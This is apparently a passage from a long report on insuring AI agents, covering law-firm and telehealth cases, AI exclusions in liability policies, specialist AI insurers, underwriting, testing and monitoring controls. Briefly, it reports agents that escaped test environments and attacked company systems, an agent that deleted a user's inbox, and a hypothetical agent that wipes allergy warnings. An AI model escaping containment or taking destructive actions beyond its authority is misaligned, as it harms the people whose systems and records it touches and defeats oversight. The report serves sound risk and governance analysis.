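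In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-driven law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm's software drafts the letters and court documents. The SRA said when it announced the authorisation that the software would take a step only with the client's approval and would not suggest case law, because AI systems sometimes invent cases. Solicitors at the firm remain accountable for what the software produces. One of the founders planned to check all of the software's work at first and move to sampling later, much as Doctronic does.

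Garfield's software is not an autonomous agent in the sense used here, because the client approves each step. A plumber chasing an unpaid bill can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but probably cannot tell whether the claim form relies on the right legal argument. Once the firm's solicitors stop reading every document, some legal mistakes will reach the court before any lawyer has had a chance to catch them.

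The main difference from Utah is that Garfield needed insurance before it could open. As a limited company, it needs the SRA's higher minimum of £3 million per claim. Each client's possible loss is small by comparison, but a software fault could affect many clients at once. If a wrong date in a template made 1,000 debts of £5,000 each unrecoverable, the total loss would be £5 million. The minimum terms let an insurer treat losses from the same act or omission as one claim, so Garfield's policy might pay only £3 million, and the firm would owe the rest.

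Garfield's insurer therefore had a veto over whether the firm opened. There is no public information on whether it also influenced the design. An underwriter would have had good reason to want the ban on case law, but the SRA had its own reasons to want it.

The published evidence on who chose each limit can be set out briefly:

| Limit | Who set it, as far as is known | Known part played by an insurer |
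|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's 192 drugs and ban on controlled substances | Doctronic proposed, Utah agreed | None |
| Doctronic's three phases of review | Doctronic proposed, Utah agreed and decides when to move on | None |
| Nolla's restriction to acne and its stages of review | Nolla and Utah | None |
| Nolla's ban on disclaimers | Utah | None |
| Garfield's client approval and ban on case law | Garfield and the SRA | Cover was compulsory, but its conditions are not public |

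The table probably understates what insurers did, because they negotiate in private while regulators publish their agreements. Utah could check Doctronic's case. The agreement lets the Office ask for any relevant information in the company's monthly reports, which could include the insurance policy.

### A licence that requires insurance

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, wants states to replace one-off agreements with a licence. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would let a company that operates clinical AI become a licensed healthcare provider. New licences would be provisional, normally for two years. The most permissive kind would let the AI diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case, but it could not prescribe controlled substances.

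The bill would solve much of Anna's problem with finding a wrongdoer. The company would owe a professional duty to any patient who reasonably relies on its licensed service, and its AI would have to meet the standard of a reasonable human clinician in the same specialty. The bill would also limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period if the company substantially complied with the rules and was not grossly negligent.

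The bill's insurance clauses are more specific than anything in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. An applicant must show professional liability cover comparable to a human specialist's, taking into account how many patients the AI sees. The suggested amounts are $1 million for each occurrence and $3 million in total. The company must also post a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that insurance does not cover. If it closes, it needs tail cover, which pays claims made after a claims-made policy ends. The tail cover must last for the state's malpractice limitation period plus one year.

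The suggested amounts look too low for a large service. Suppose an AI handles a million renewals a year and ten of them lead to awards of $1 million each. The policy would pay $3 million and the bond perhaps $50,000, leaving almost $7 million for the company to pay. A doctor with the same policy sees a few thousand patients a year and is very unlikely to face ten such awards at once. The instruction to consider scale would let an official demand more cover, but the bill gives no formula for the amount.

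Iowa's version, *House Study Bill 766*, is weaker on this point. It requires cover "equivalent to that required for a human specialist in the same field" and does not mention the number of patients. Iowa law does not generally require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, although hospitals often require it. A company could therefore argue that the clause requires very little. The drafters presumably meant the cover that specialists normally buy, and should have written that.

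Two other provisions would weaken the insurance requirement in both versions. If the licensing authority missed its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days after receiving a complete application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. It would only have to swear that it met the insurance and other requirements. Companies would also have to keep each version of their software for only two years. Malpractice claims often take longer than that, so a company could delete the best evidence of what went wrong while still insured for the claim.

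The bill does not appear to have become law anywhere by early December 2026. The published Iowa text is an early committee draft with no bill number. The Cicero Institute issued the first version of the bill as the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) in January and the revised version in August. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a similar *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for its members to debate, but has not yet adopted it as official policy.

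The AMA instead released a governance framework for AI agents in healthcare in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by industry groups to provide guidance in the absence of federal regulation. The framework can help a hospital decide whether to use an agent, but it does not license the agent's developer or give a patient anyone new to sue. It could have more force if an insurer made compliance a condition of cover. Like the Cicero Institute, the AMA wants insurance to be compulsory.

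Under the Cicero bill, a state official would still set the formal limits. During the provisional period the official could cap the number of patients, restrict the AI to certain conditions, or require doctors to review its first cases. But a general rule restricting what licensed AI could do would need support from two-thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. The bill's stated aim is to stop established professions from using regulation to keep out competitors.

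Insurers would face no such restriction. A malpractice insurer could refuse to cover any AI that prescribes without a doctor, and would not need a vote, evidence or a published reason. If every insurer refused, no company could honestly meet the requirements for the most permissive licence. The bill is meant to remove the profession's veto through the licensing board, but doctors own some of the largest American malpractice insurers, so the veto could move to the insurance market. A state could avoid this by providing a basic layer of cover itself, as Oregon does for lawyers, but the bill does not include an insurer of last resort.

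## How are insurers excluding AI from existing policies?

An insurer can renew a company's policy but add an exclusion for AI losses. American insurers spent much of 2026 getting regulators' permission to add these exclusions, mostly to general business policies. An injured patient's compensation depends more on malpractice and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, where such exclusions seem to be rarer but can do more damage.

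### The end of silent AI cover

Most liability policies describe the kinds of harm they cover without mentioning the tools involved. When businesses began using AI, their existing policies therefore covered many of the resulting losses, even though insurers had never priced them, which is known as silent AI cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to what happened about twenty years ago, when insurers realised that ordinary property and liability policies might have to pay for hacking and stolen data. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

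Insurers have introduced AI exclusions before most of the replacement cover is available. When the industry's standard general liability wording changed to deal with cyber risk, businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no equivalent for AI was available from admitted insurers, which are those that a state licenses and whose policy forms it reviews. Specialist AI cover exists outside that system, but few businesses have it.

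Insurers have little claims history to help them price AI risks, and they worry that one fault could produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed. Insurers also often don't know which clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and found that they collected little information about clients' AI use.

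Of the four kinds of loss the survey analysed, underwriters rated professional indemnity claims over bad AI advice highest overall. About 58% thought such a loss might reach the full policy limit, yet 89% considered their clients' precautions adequate. These percentages are rough, since no more than 19 people answered the questions on this scenario, but they suggest that these underwriters were more uncertain than alarmed.

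### The three ISO forms

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add any of three optional exclusions for generative AI to American general liability policies, which cover everyday business accidents such as a customer slipping on a wet floor. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote the exclusions. It also drafts the standard wording on which most of these policies are based.

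| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. Products and completed operations cover is for harm caused by goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

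PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three forms and concludes that adding one will generally reduce a policyholder's cover, because earlier policies did not specifically exclude generative AI. It also describes the forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never written with this risk in mind. In a dispute over an older policy, the policyholder would stress the first point and the insurer the second.

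ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as any system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The word "responses" makes the definition very broad. A language model that chats with patients clearly qualifies. A simpler program trained on old records to answer only "renew" or "refer to a doctor" arguably qualifies too, although few engineers would call it generative. A fixed list of dangerous drug pairs does not, because nobody trained it on data. Some insurers have gone further in their own filings and named autonomous agents in the definition, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of American insurance agents.

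The phrase "arising out of" widens the exclusion further. If a policy excluded only injuries "caused by" AI, the policyholder could argue that something else was the real cause. American courts generally interpret "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, although the test varies by state and judges tend to read exclusions narrowly.

Suppose a clinic uses AI to write its cleaning rota, the AI leaves out the entrance on a rainy day, and a visitor slips. The clinic could argue that the wet floor caused the fall and that any staff member could have mopped it. That argument is reasonable if the policy excludes losses "caused by" AI, but much weaker if it excludes losses "arising out of" AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, similarly warns builders that the exclusion may apply when AI is only one of several factors in a loss.

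### Berkley's broader exclusion

In 2025 the American insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for three kinds of policy that ISO's forms do not change. These are E and O policies, directors' and officers' policies, which cover claims over how people run a company, and fiduciary policies, which cover those who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full text. It removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". The examples in the text include:

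- inadequate policies, procedures or training on AI
- any product or service that incorporates AI
- failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI
- promises made by a chatbot, as in the Air Canada case.

Berkley's exclusion covers any machine-based system, generative or not, that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, Gale (2025) traces this wording to a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote for use in legislation. He points out that even a statistical model might fit. A doctor's calculator for estimating heart attack risk could therefore count as AI.

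Other insurers have struggled with definitions. Gale found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". In a filing it later withdrew, Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content a tool produces and left out the tool itself. Judges usually resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy, so a careless definition may leave clients with more cover than the insurer intended.

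The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a broad exclusion from an actual policy. It applies to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, and to the cost of defending them. The firm advises policyholders to negotiate.

### What Lloyd's underwriters have discussed

The Lloyd's Market Association drafts model clauses for its members, but its main AI publications of 2026 do not include a model AI exclusion. The nearest thing is an "absolute exclusion" in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), slides that a DAC Beachcroft lawyer presented to the association's wordings forum in April. The exclusion closely follows Berkley's text, which is evidence that London underwriters are considering that wording, but not that they have adopted it. Hopkins also proposed questions for application forms, starting with who would check the AI's output and what qualifications they had. A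 company with a fully autonomous agent would have to answer that nobody checks the output before the agent acts on it.

London insurers may already have excluded some AI losses without mentioning AI. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* (2026) sorts existing cyber clauses into three grades by how much AI risk they leave with the insurer. The risk is low if the clause excludes cyber losses and high if it expressly covers them. Errors and omissions (E&O) clauses appear in all three grades, so two law firms with otherwise similar policies could find that one is covered for an AI mistake and the other is not covered for the same mistake. The cyber exclusion in the Australian MIPS policy creates similar uncertainty for doctors.

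British and American insurers may be diverging in how they treat AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that explicitly covers AI in major commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

### Anna's claim under the new wording

If the telehealth company that renewed Anna's lisinopril had a general liability policy with form CG 40 47 attached, the form would probably not affect her claim against the company. General liability policies for healthcare businesses usually exclude professional services already, so the company would turn to its malpractice or E and O policy.

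If that policy does not mention AI, the company still has to show that the agent's mistake falls within its basic cover. If the policy contains the Berkley exclusion that Haynes Boone quotes, the insurer could refuse to pay damages or legal fees. The exclusion would also apply to Anna's claim that the company supervised the agent carelessly, because it includes claims over inadequate procedures. If the same policy insured the doctor named on the prescription, he would lose his cover as well. No published malpractice policy is known to contain Berkley's exclusion, but Berkley wrote it for E and O policies, which a technology company offering consultations might well buy.

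Insurers could also distinguish between AI that advises and AI that acts. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, suggest that an E and O underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice a language model's mistake, but will not cover a fault in the policyholder's own systems or software. An insurer taking this approach would refuse to pay for Anna's injury because the agent acted alone, but would have paid if a doctor had read the agent's recommendation and missed the interaction.

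Anna's lawyers may therefore avoid mentioning the agent. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover often depends on how the claimant describes the wrong. American insurers usually read the complaint to decide whether they must defend a case. If Anna alleges only that the company renewed a prescription without ordering a blood test, the insurer may have to pay for the defence at first. But Berkley's exclusion applies to actual as well as alleged use of AI, so the insurer could still refuse to pay damages once the agent's role came out.

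The ISO forms could matter much more to the agent's developer. If Anna proves that the agent was defective, the developer would normally claim on its general liability or products policy, but CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 may have removed bodily injury cover from that policy. Many technology E and O policies also exclude bodily injury, because their insurers expect a general liability policy to pay for it. A developer could therefore buy both policies and have no cover for the most serious harm its agent can do.

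How a service is classified could also decide which exclusion applies. The Lloyd's Market Association lists negligent care by an AI avatar as a possible medical malpractice loss, but self-harm after a conversation with a chatbot as a possible general liability loss. If a wellness app tells users that it does not practise medicine, its owner may have no malpractice cover, and an ISO exclusion may have removed its general liability cover.

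### Filings and policies in force

American insurers usually have to file new wording with state regulators before they use it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched these filings and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. One form filed in 40 states could account for 40 of these records. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of the records were already in force, which means that the insurer could use the form in that state, but not that any customer's policy contained it.

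The trade press has blurred this distinction. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) uses the 2,369 records as evidence, but nothing in the article supports the number of policies in its headline. It names five large insurers (Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG) that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026), published two days later, reports that most insurers still do not mention AI.

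The Big “I” article reports an analysis by Insuraviews, which tracks filings, covering January to 21 April 2026. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only when a claim exceeds the limit of another policy. Regulators had approved more than 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%. The rejections were usually because the wording was too broad, the definition was poor or the exclusion conflicted with a state AI law. Insurers made only 342 exclusion filings of any kind for professional liability, compared with 2,389 for general liability, so few of the AI exclusions can have been for professional liability.

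Insurers often file forms they may never use. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter can apply case by case. Filings also don't cover the whole market, because surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks outside the admitted system, generally do not have to file their wording. According to the same article, some of them had introduced AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect. The article also quotes a founder of Testudo predicting that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. Testudo sells replacement cover, so it had a commercial interest in that prediction.

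Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer, said in the same article that there was not yet a leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions, and that she expected the first disputes to involve errors and omissions policies and directors' policies. No court appears to have ruled on any of these exclusions as of early December.

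### Cyber policies and agents without a hacker

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their cover. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction. The attacks caused no reported damage, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that they exposed a problem with policies designed around hackers. Most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause the same loss using access the company deliberately gave it.

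For example, a hospital might let an AI agent remove duplicate entries from its medical records. The agent deletes thousands of genuine allergy warnings, and the hospital cancels operations for three days while staff restore them. Because nobody broke in, the hospital may have trouble showing its cyber insurer that a security event occurred. If a doctor gives penicillin to a patient whose allergy warning was deleted, the patient's claim belongs under the malpractice policy, but the malpractice insurer may cite a cyber exclusion.

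Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording in August. QBE said its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. In September Beazley introduced a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Neither clearly helps the hospital, because its agent was neither attacking nor under attack. Some executives told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including for faults in one model that hit many companies at once. Another possibility was to treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a non-cyber loss. That would exclude most bad clinical decisions by a prescribing agent from cyber cover, although a cyber policy was never likely to compensate an injured patient.

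### Do businesses stop using AI when they lose cover?

The little evidence available suggests that most businesses keep using AI when insurers exclude it, although CSIS argues that uninsurable activities are in effect prohibited. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 leaders in commercial contracting by the software company ServiceTitan, in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, insurers went from having no generative AI exclusions on file to thousands.

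This does not show that contractors knowingly went uninsured. Many may have policies without an exclusion, and others may not have read theirs. Contractors also used AI mainly for tasks such as estimating costs, which is much less likely to injure anyone than prescribing drugs.

An exclusion also puts less pressure on a business than a refusal to insure it. The business keeps its policy and can still show customers a certificate of insurance, which may not list the exclusion. Lam argues that, without exclusions, some underwriters would refuse to insure clients whose AI worried them. If he is right, excluding AI may help a company keep using it, because the company stays insured for everything else. The company then bears the AI risk, as do the people it injures if it cannot pay.

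Large companies can also choose to use AI without commercial insurance for it. Fenwick describes growing interest in captives, which are insurers that a company sets up and owns to cover its own risks. A hospital group could use one to pay for AI claims that its commercial insurers exclude. The group would still have a strong reason to prevent mistakes, since the money is its own. A small telehealth company could not afford a captive.

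Exclusions are most likely to stop a business when someone else checks its cover. Gallagher warns that the ISO exclusion could put a builder in breach of contract or prevent it from bidding for public work, but gives no example. In medicine, the closest equivalent is the Medical Protection Society's refusal to help with fully autonomous systems. A British doctor who relies on the society and lets an agent make decisions may lack the cover that the Medical Act requires for that work. If so, she would have to find another provider or switch the agent off. There is no published case of a doctor or company switching off an agent for this reason.

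Some businesses may instead limit what their agents do. The Insuraviews analysts expect some insurers to exclude AI entirely and others to make exceptions for uses that the client has disclosed and the insurer can audit. For such an exception, an insurer could require a clinician to approve each decision, which would return the agent to an advisory role. But a company could meet that condition by having the clinician approve decisions without reading them, unless the insurer also checked how long the clinician spent on each one.

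## How does an insurer underwrite an AI agent?

Some insurers exclude AI losses, but others sell affirmative AI cover, which names AI failures as an insured cause of loss. Suppose the telehealth company in Anna's case had applied for such a policy before it launched its prescribing agent, which it expected to conduct 1,000,000 consultations a year. An underwriter would have decided whether to insure the agent, at what price, up to what limit and on what conditions, some of which would have restricted what the agent could do.

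Many technology companies face much less scrutiny. They can buy ordinary technology errors and omissions cover with an AI endorsement, according to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers. For these policies, insurers look at revenue, headcount, industry and past claims but do not assess the AI, so the telehealth company would pay the same premium however accurate or dangerous its agent was.

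### The specialist insurers

Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are Lloyd's coverholders, which means they can assess applicants and issue policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. Armilla (2025) launched its policy with the insurer Chaucer and others at Lloyd's, and Atrium is one of three insurers backing Testudo's. Coverholders usually earn commission on premiums, so they can make money on policies that lose money for the insurers, unless their contracts also tie their pay to profit.

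When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to combine insurance with audits and certification. One of its founders had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The German reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud detection model, and now sells such cover under the name aiSure, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

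Two companies entered the market in late 2026. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, began selling a policy for small American businesses that use agents, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced $10 million in funding, according to *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (Insurance Journal, 2026). *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor plans to block agents' bad decisions and insure the remaining risk.

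The table relies mostly on the sellers' own descriptions, which may be more generous than the policy wording.

| Company | What it examines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Each AI system, using a technical review and its own risk data | Legal costs and liability when AI fails, up to $25 million |
| Testudo | AI lawsuits and an external review of the business | Other people's claims over generative AI output, up to $9.25 million |
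| Munich Re | How the developer builds the model, and its past performance | Losses when a model does worse than an agreed standard |
| AIUC | Audits and tests under its own standard, AIUC-1 | Losses from certified agents, with Beazley as insurer |
| Cowbell | AI factors within its cyber risk rating | The business's own losses and other people's claims after an "AI Incident" |
| Harbor | The agent's actions as they happen | The risk that remains after blocking |

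### Would the policy pay for Anna's injury?

The telehealth company needs cover for serious injuries, and performance cover may not provide it. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI. If the AI overvalues a house in a way a human valuer would not have, Munich Re covers the bank's loss without a court having to find the bank liable. Missing a well-known drug interaction would probably meet a similar test. But Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small errors, and an injury like Anna's is rare and expensive.

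A trigger based on average performance may also leave expected errors uncovered. In 2025, Armilla said that its policy would have applied to the Air Canada case if the chatbot's performance had fallen significantly below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. Suppose the telehealth company's agent is expected to make one serious error in 20,000 consultations, and it makes errors at that rate. Anna's case is then one of the year's 50 expected errors, and an insurer with this kind of trigger could refuse to pay because the agent has not underperformed. Armilla's launch announcement describes the trigger more broadly, as including critical errors that lead to damages, so the company would have to check which description matches the contract.

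Cowbell's trigger fits an autonomous agent better. Bacudo reports that it includes cases where an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* reports that Klaimee, a startup founded in 2026, similarly says its cover applies when an agent acts on its own. These policies are meant to cover risks that some E and O underwriters want to avoid, but any of them might still exclude bodily injury, as many technology policies do. Armilla does not list healthcare among the sectors it serves. A telehealth company may therefore still need a malpractice insurer, as Doctronic did.

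Some losses could fall under several policies. Chaucer and Armilla sell a package called Vanguard AI and, according to Chaucer, agree in advance how to divide a loss between Chaucer's cyber and technology cover and Armilla's AI policy. This could spare a hospital whose agent deletes genuine allergy warnings from waiting while two insurers argue over whether the cause was a cyber incident.

### Defining what the agent may do

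An underwriter cannot price "an AI agent" in general, because the same model could schedule appointments or prescribe blood thinners. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, uses "operating envelope" to mean the tasks, users, data, tools and limits within which an organisation has approved an AI system. The telehealth company's operating envelope might allow the agent to renew drugs on a fixed list for up to 90 days, read the patient's pharmacy history and send prescriptions, but not to start a drug or change a dose.

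The submission includes the July 2026 text of AIUC-1, a standard under which a company should restrict its agent to approved software functions, check each instruction before it takes effect, and set rate limits and transaction caps. A shop might cap its agent's refunds at $500 per customer and $5,000 a day. If the agent went wrong on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday morning, the shop could lose at most $20,000 over four calendar days. A prescribing agent spends little money, so a cap on the number of renewals would matter more. With a cap of 4,000 a day, a fault that staff find within a day can affect at most 4,000 patients.

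AIUC-1 makes human approval of sensitive actions optional, so a certified agent can prescribe without a doctor if it stays within its permissions. The Medical Protection Society, by contrast, refuses to help with fully autonomous systems, however well a company has limited them.

The standard also seems to be written for other businesses. It gives healthcare advice as an example of out-of-scope output that a company should prevent, but giving healthcare advice is the telehealth agent's whole job. The company would have to add medical risks, such as missed drug interactions, to the testers' list. Otherwise, the agent could pass tests for offensive language and leaked data without anyone checking whether it prescribes safely.

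### Testing

An underwriter or an outside laboratory could test the agent by running thousands of consultations with simulated patients. One patient might mention spironolactone only at the end, another might misspell it, and another might call it "the water tablet from the other clinic". The tester would check whether the agent sent each case to a clinician. AIUC-1 requires outside tests for harmful output, invented facts and unauthorised actions at least every three months.

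As with Doctronic's first 250 patients, a perfect score may be weak evidence about rare errors. If an agent makes no serious error in 5,000 realistic tests, an insurer can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,700. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 tests without a serious error. Software can run that many tests quite cheaply, but making the simulated patients resemble real ones is harder. Testers who try to trick the agent may find more faults, but the error rate in their tests is not an estimate of the rate among ordinary patients.

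Munich Re says it reviews how the developer builds and updates a model, then uses historical performance data to estimate the chance of underperformance. This works best when the model has done the same job for some time and the correct answers are known. A fraud model may have a history of millions of transactions. A new prescribing agent has no such history, and a company may never find out about many of the agent's mistakes.

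Testudo relies less on testing. It can assess a business from outside and reviews existing AI lawsuits, according to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*. This is quicker for the applicant, which does not have to share patient records. But as Proeve argues, an outsider who looks at a public chatbot learns nothing about an agent's authority or approval thresholds. An external review would probably not show whether an agent refers every new medicine to a doctor.

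AIUC wrote the standard, conducts the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so a lenient test could help it sell both a certificate and a policy. Proeve objects that test results are not independent when the tester is also the insurer. Zeltser, who writes about cybersecurity, adds that AIUC accredits the auditors, while the vendor chooses among them and decides which agent to certify.

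One argument for the arrangement is that an insurer that has to pay for a bad agent has more reason to test it properly than an auditor who is paid either way. This applies more clearly to Beazley, which insures the risk, than to AIUC, so the argument's strength depends largely on whether Beazley checks AIUC's tests. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should not replace a financial institution's own judgement.

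### Checking supervision and records

Underwriters also ask who supervises the agent. They can compare the number of referrals with the staff rota to check whether the doctors have time to do the work, which an organisation chart doesn't show. Suppose the agent handles a million consultations a year and sends 5% of them to a doctor. That is about 137 referrals a day, and at six minutes each they need nearly 14 hours of a doctor's time. If the company has only one doctor on an eight-hour shift, patients will wait or the doctor will skim their cases.

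Cyber insurers have learned not to rely on questionnaires alone. Proeve recalls applicants saying they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, when half the time they had not set it up properly. An applicant could as easily tick a box saying that "a clinician reviews high-risk cases". A month of records showing when each doctor opened and closed each case would be harder to fake.

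An agent's records matter for both pricing and claims. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and how hard it was to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Under AIUC-1, a company should log an agent's inputs, steps and outputs, but keeping a full record of every tool the agent used and protecting the logs against tampering are optional.

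AIUC recommends relying on records of an agent's actions, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. For Anna's consultation, the useful record would show that she mentioned spironolactone, whether the agent sent that name to the interaction checker, and what the checker returned.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such records to set prices. Insurers would measure risk separately for each customer, task and record of the agent's actions, so a renewal with a complete medical history could cost less to insure than one with gaps.

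### Setting the price

With invented but plausible figures, the underwriter could work out a premium in four steps.

1. The agent makes one serious error in every 20,000 consultations, so 1,000,000 consultations produce 50.
2. Of those errors, 4% lead to claims, which makes two claims a year.
3. Each claim costs $400,000, including legal fees, so the expected loss is $800,000.
4. The insurer aims for a loss ratio of 60%, meaning that 60 cents of every premium dollar goes to claims and the rest pays for commission, staff, reinsurance and profit. It therefore charges $800,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $1.33 million.

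That is $1.33 per consultation. If the company agrees to pay the first $100,000 of each claim, the insurer's expected loss falls to $600,000 and the premium falls to $1 million.

All of these inputs are uncertain, and their errors multiply. The 5,000 clean tests described above cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,700. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 24 claims, an expected loss of $9.4 million and a premium of nearly $16 million. The 4% could also be too low. Many patients injured by doctors never learn that there was a mistake, but an agent's logs may make mistakes easier to find, which would lead to more claims per error.

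Lawsuit data may not help much in estimating the cost of a claim either. Reinsurance News reports that settlements in AI cases average around $4 million, ten times the figure in the example. But the most common claims concern broken contracts, privacy and misrepresentation, and the data likely omit small disputes that never reached court. A malpractice insurer's old files on missed drug interactions would probably be a better guide to what Anna's injury might cost.

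### Conditions that restrict the agent

The underwriter might offer the telehealth company a policy on these terms, which are invented but mostly resemble controls in AIUC-1:

- Barred tasks. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.
- Required escalation. It must send any patient who reports a new medicine to a clinician before renewing anything.
- A volume cap. It may issue no more than 4,000 renewals a day.
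- Notice of changes. The company must tell the insurer 30 days before it replaces the model, rewrites the agent's instructions or changes the drug database, except for urgent safety fixes.
- Records. The company must keep each consultation, and the version of the model that conducted it, until the time limit for claims has passed.

If the company and its agent had followed the escalation rule, a clinician would have seen Anna's case. The rule also lowers the premium. Suppose patients with a new medicine make up 5% of consultations but account for 40% of serious errors, and assume for simplicity that doctors make none. Sending those patients to doctors cuts the expected loss to $480,000 and the premium to $800,000, which saves the company about $533,000. If a doctor's review costs $8, the 50,000 reviews cost $400,000, and the company gains by accepting the rule. At $12 each, the reviews cost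 $600,000. The company would then rather pay the higher premium, and the rule would protect those patients only if the insurer insisted on it.

Xu and colleagues suggest a similar test for automation as a whole: letting an agent act alone is acceptable when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The result depends on whose benefit and risk the company counts. If a policy limit or a weak legal claim leaves patients without full compensation for some injuries, automation can pass the test even when patients lose more than the company gains.

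An insurer also has to decide what happens when the company or the agent breaks a condition. The insurer has a good reason to refuse the claim if the company turned off the escalation rule to save money. But if the agent ignored the rule because of a fault, the loss is the kind the company wanted to insure against, so a policy that made the agent's own compliance a strict condition would be worth very little. Cowbell's trigger seems to cover such faults, since it includes failure to operate within established controls.

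### Monitoring updates and blocking actions

Within months of testing an agent, an underwriter may be insuring a different one. AIUC recommends reassessment after changes to the model, its instructions, its tools or its patients, among other things. AIUC-1 also requires companies to decide which changes need formal approval and to name someone responsible for each. But internal approval does not notify the insurer, so the insurer has to require notice in the policy.

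The standard gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change large enough to need approval. That threshold could be far too lax for rare injuries. If serious errors double from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises from $800,000 to $1.6 million, but accuracy falls only from 99.995% to 99.99%, far less than 10%. The serious error rate rises by 100%, so the insurer should specify which figure the company must track.

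Most insurers influence an agent only through its owner, but Harbor proposes to supervise the agent directly. According to Insurance Business, it wants to monitor every agent a company runs and block bad decisions before they take effect. In the telehealth service, such a system could check the agent's renewals before they reached the pharmacy and hold any that combined lisinopril with spironolactone.

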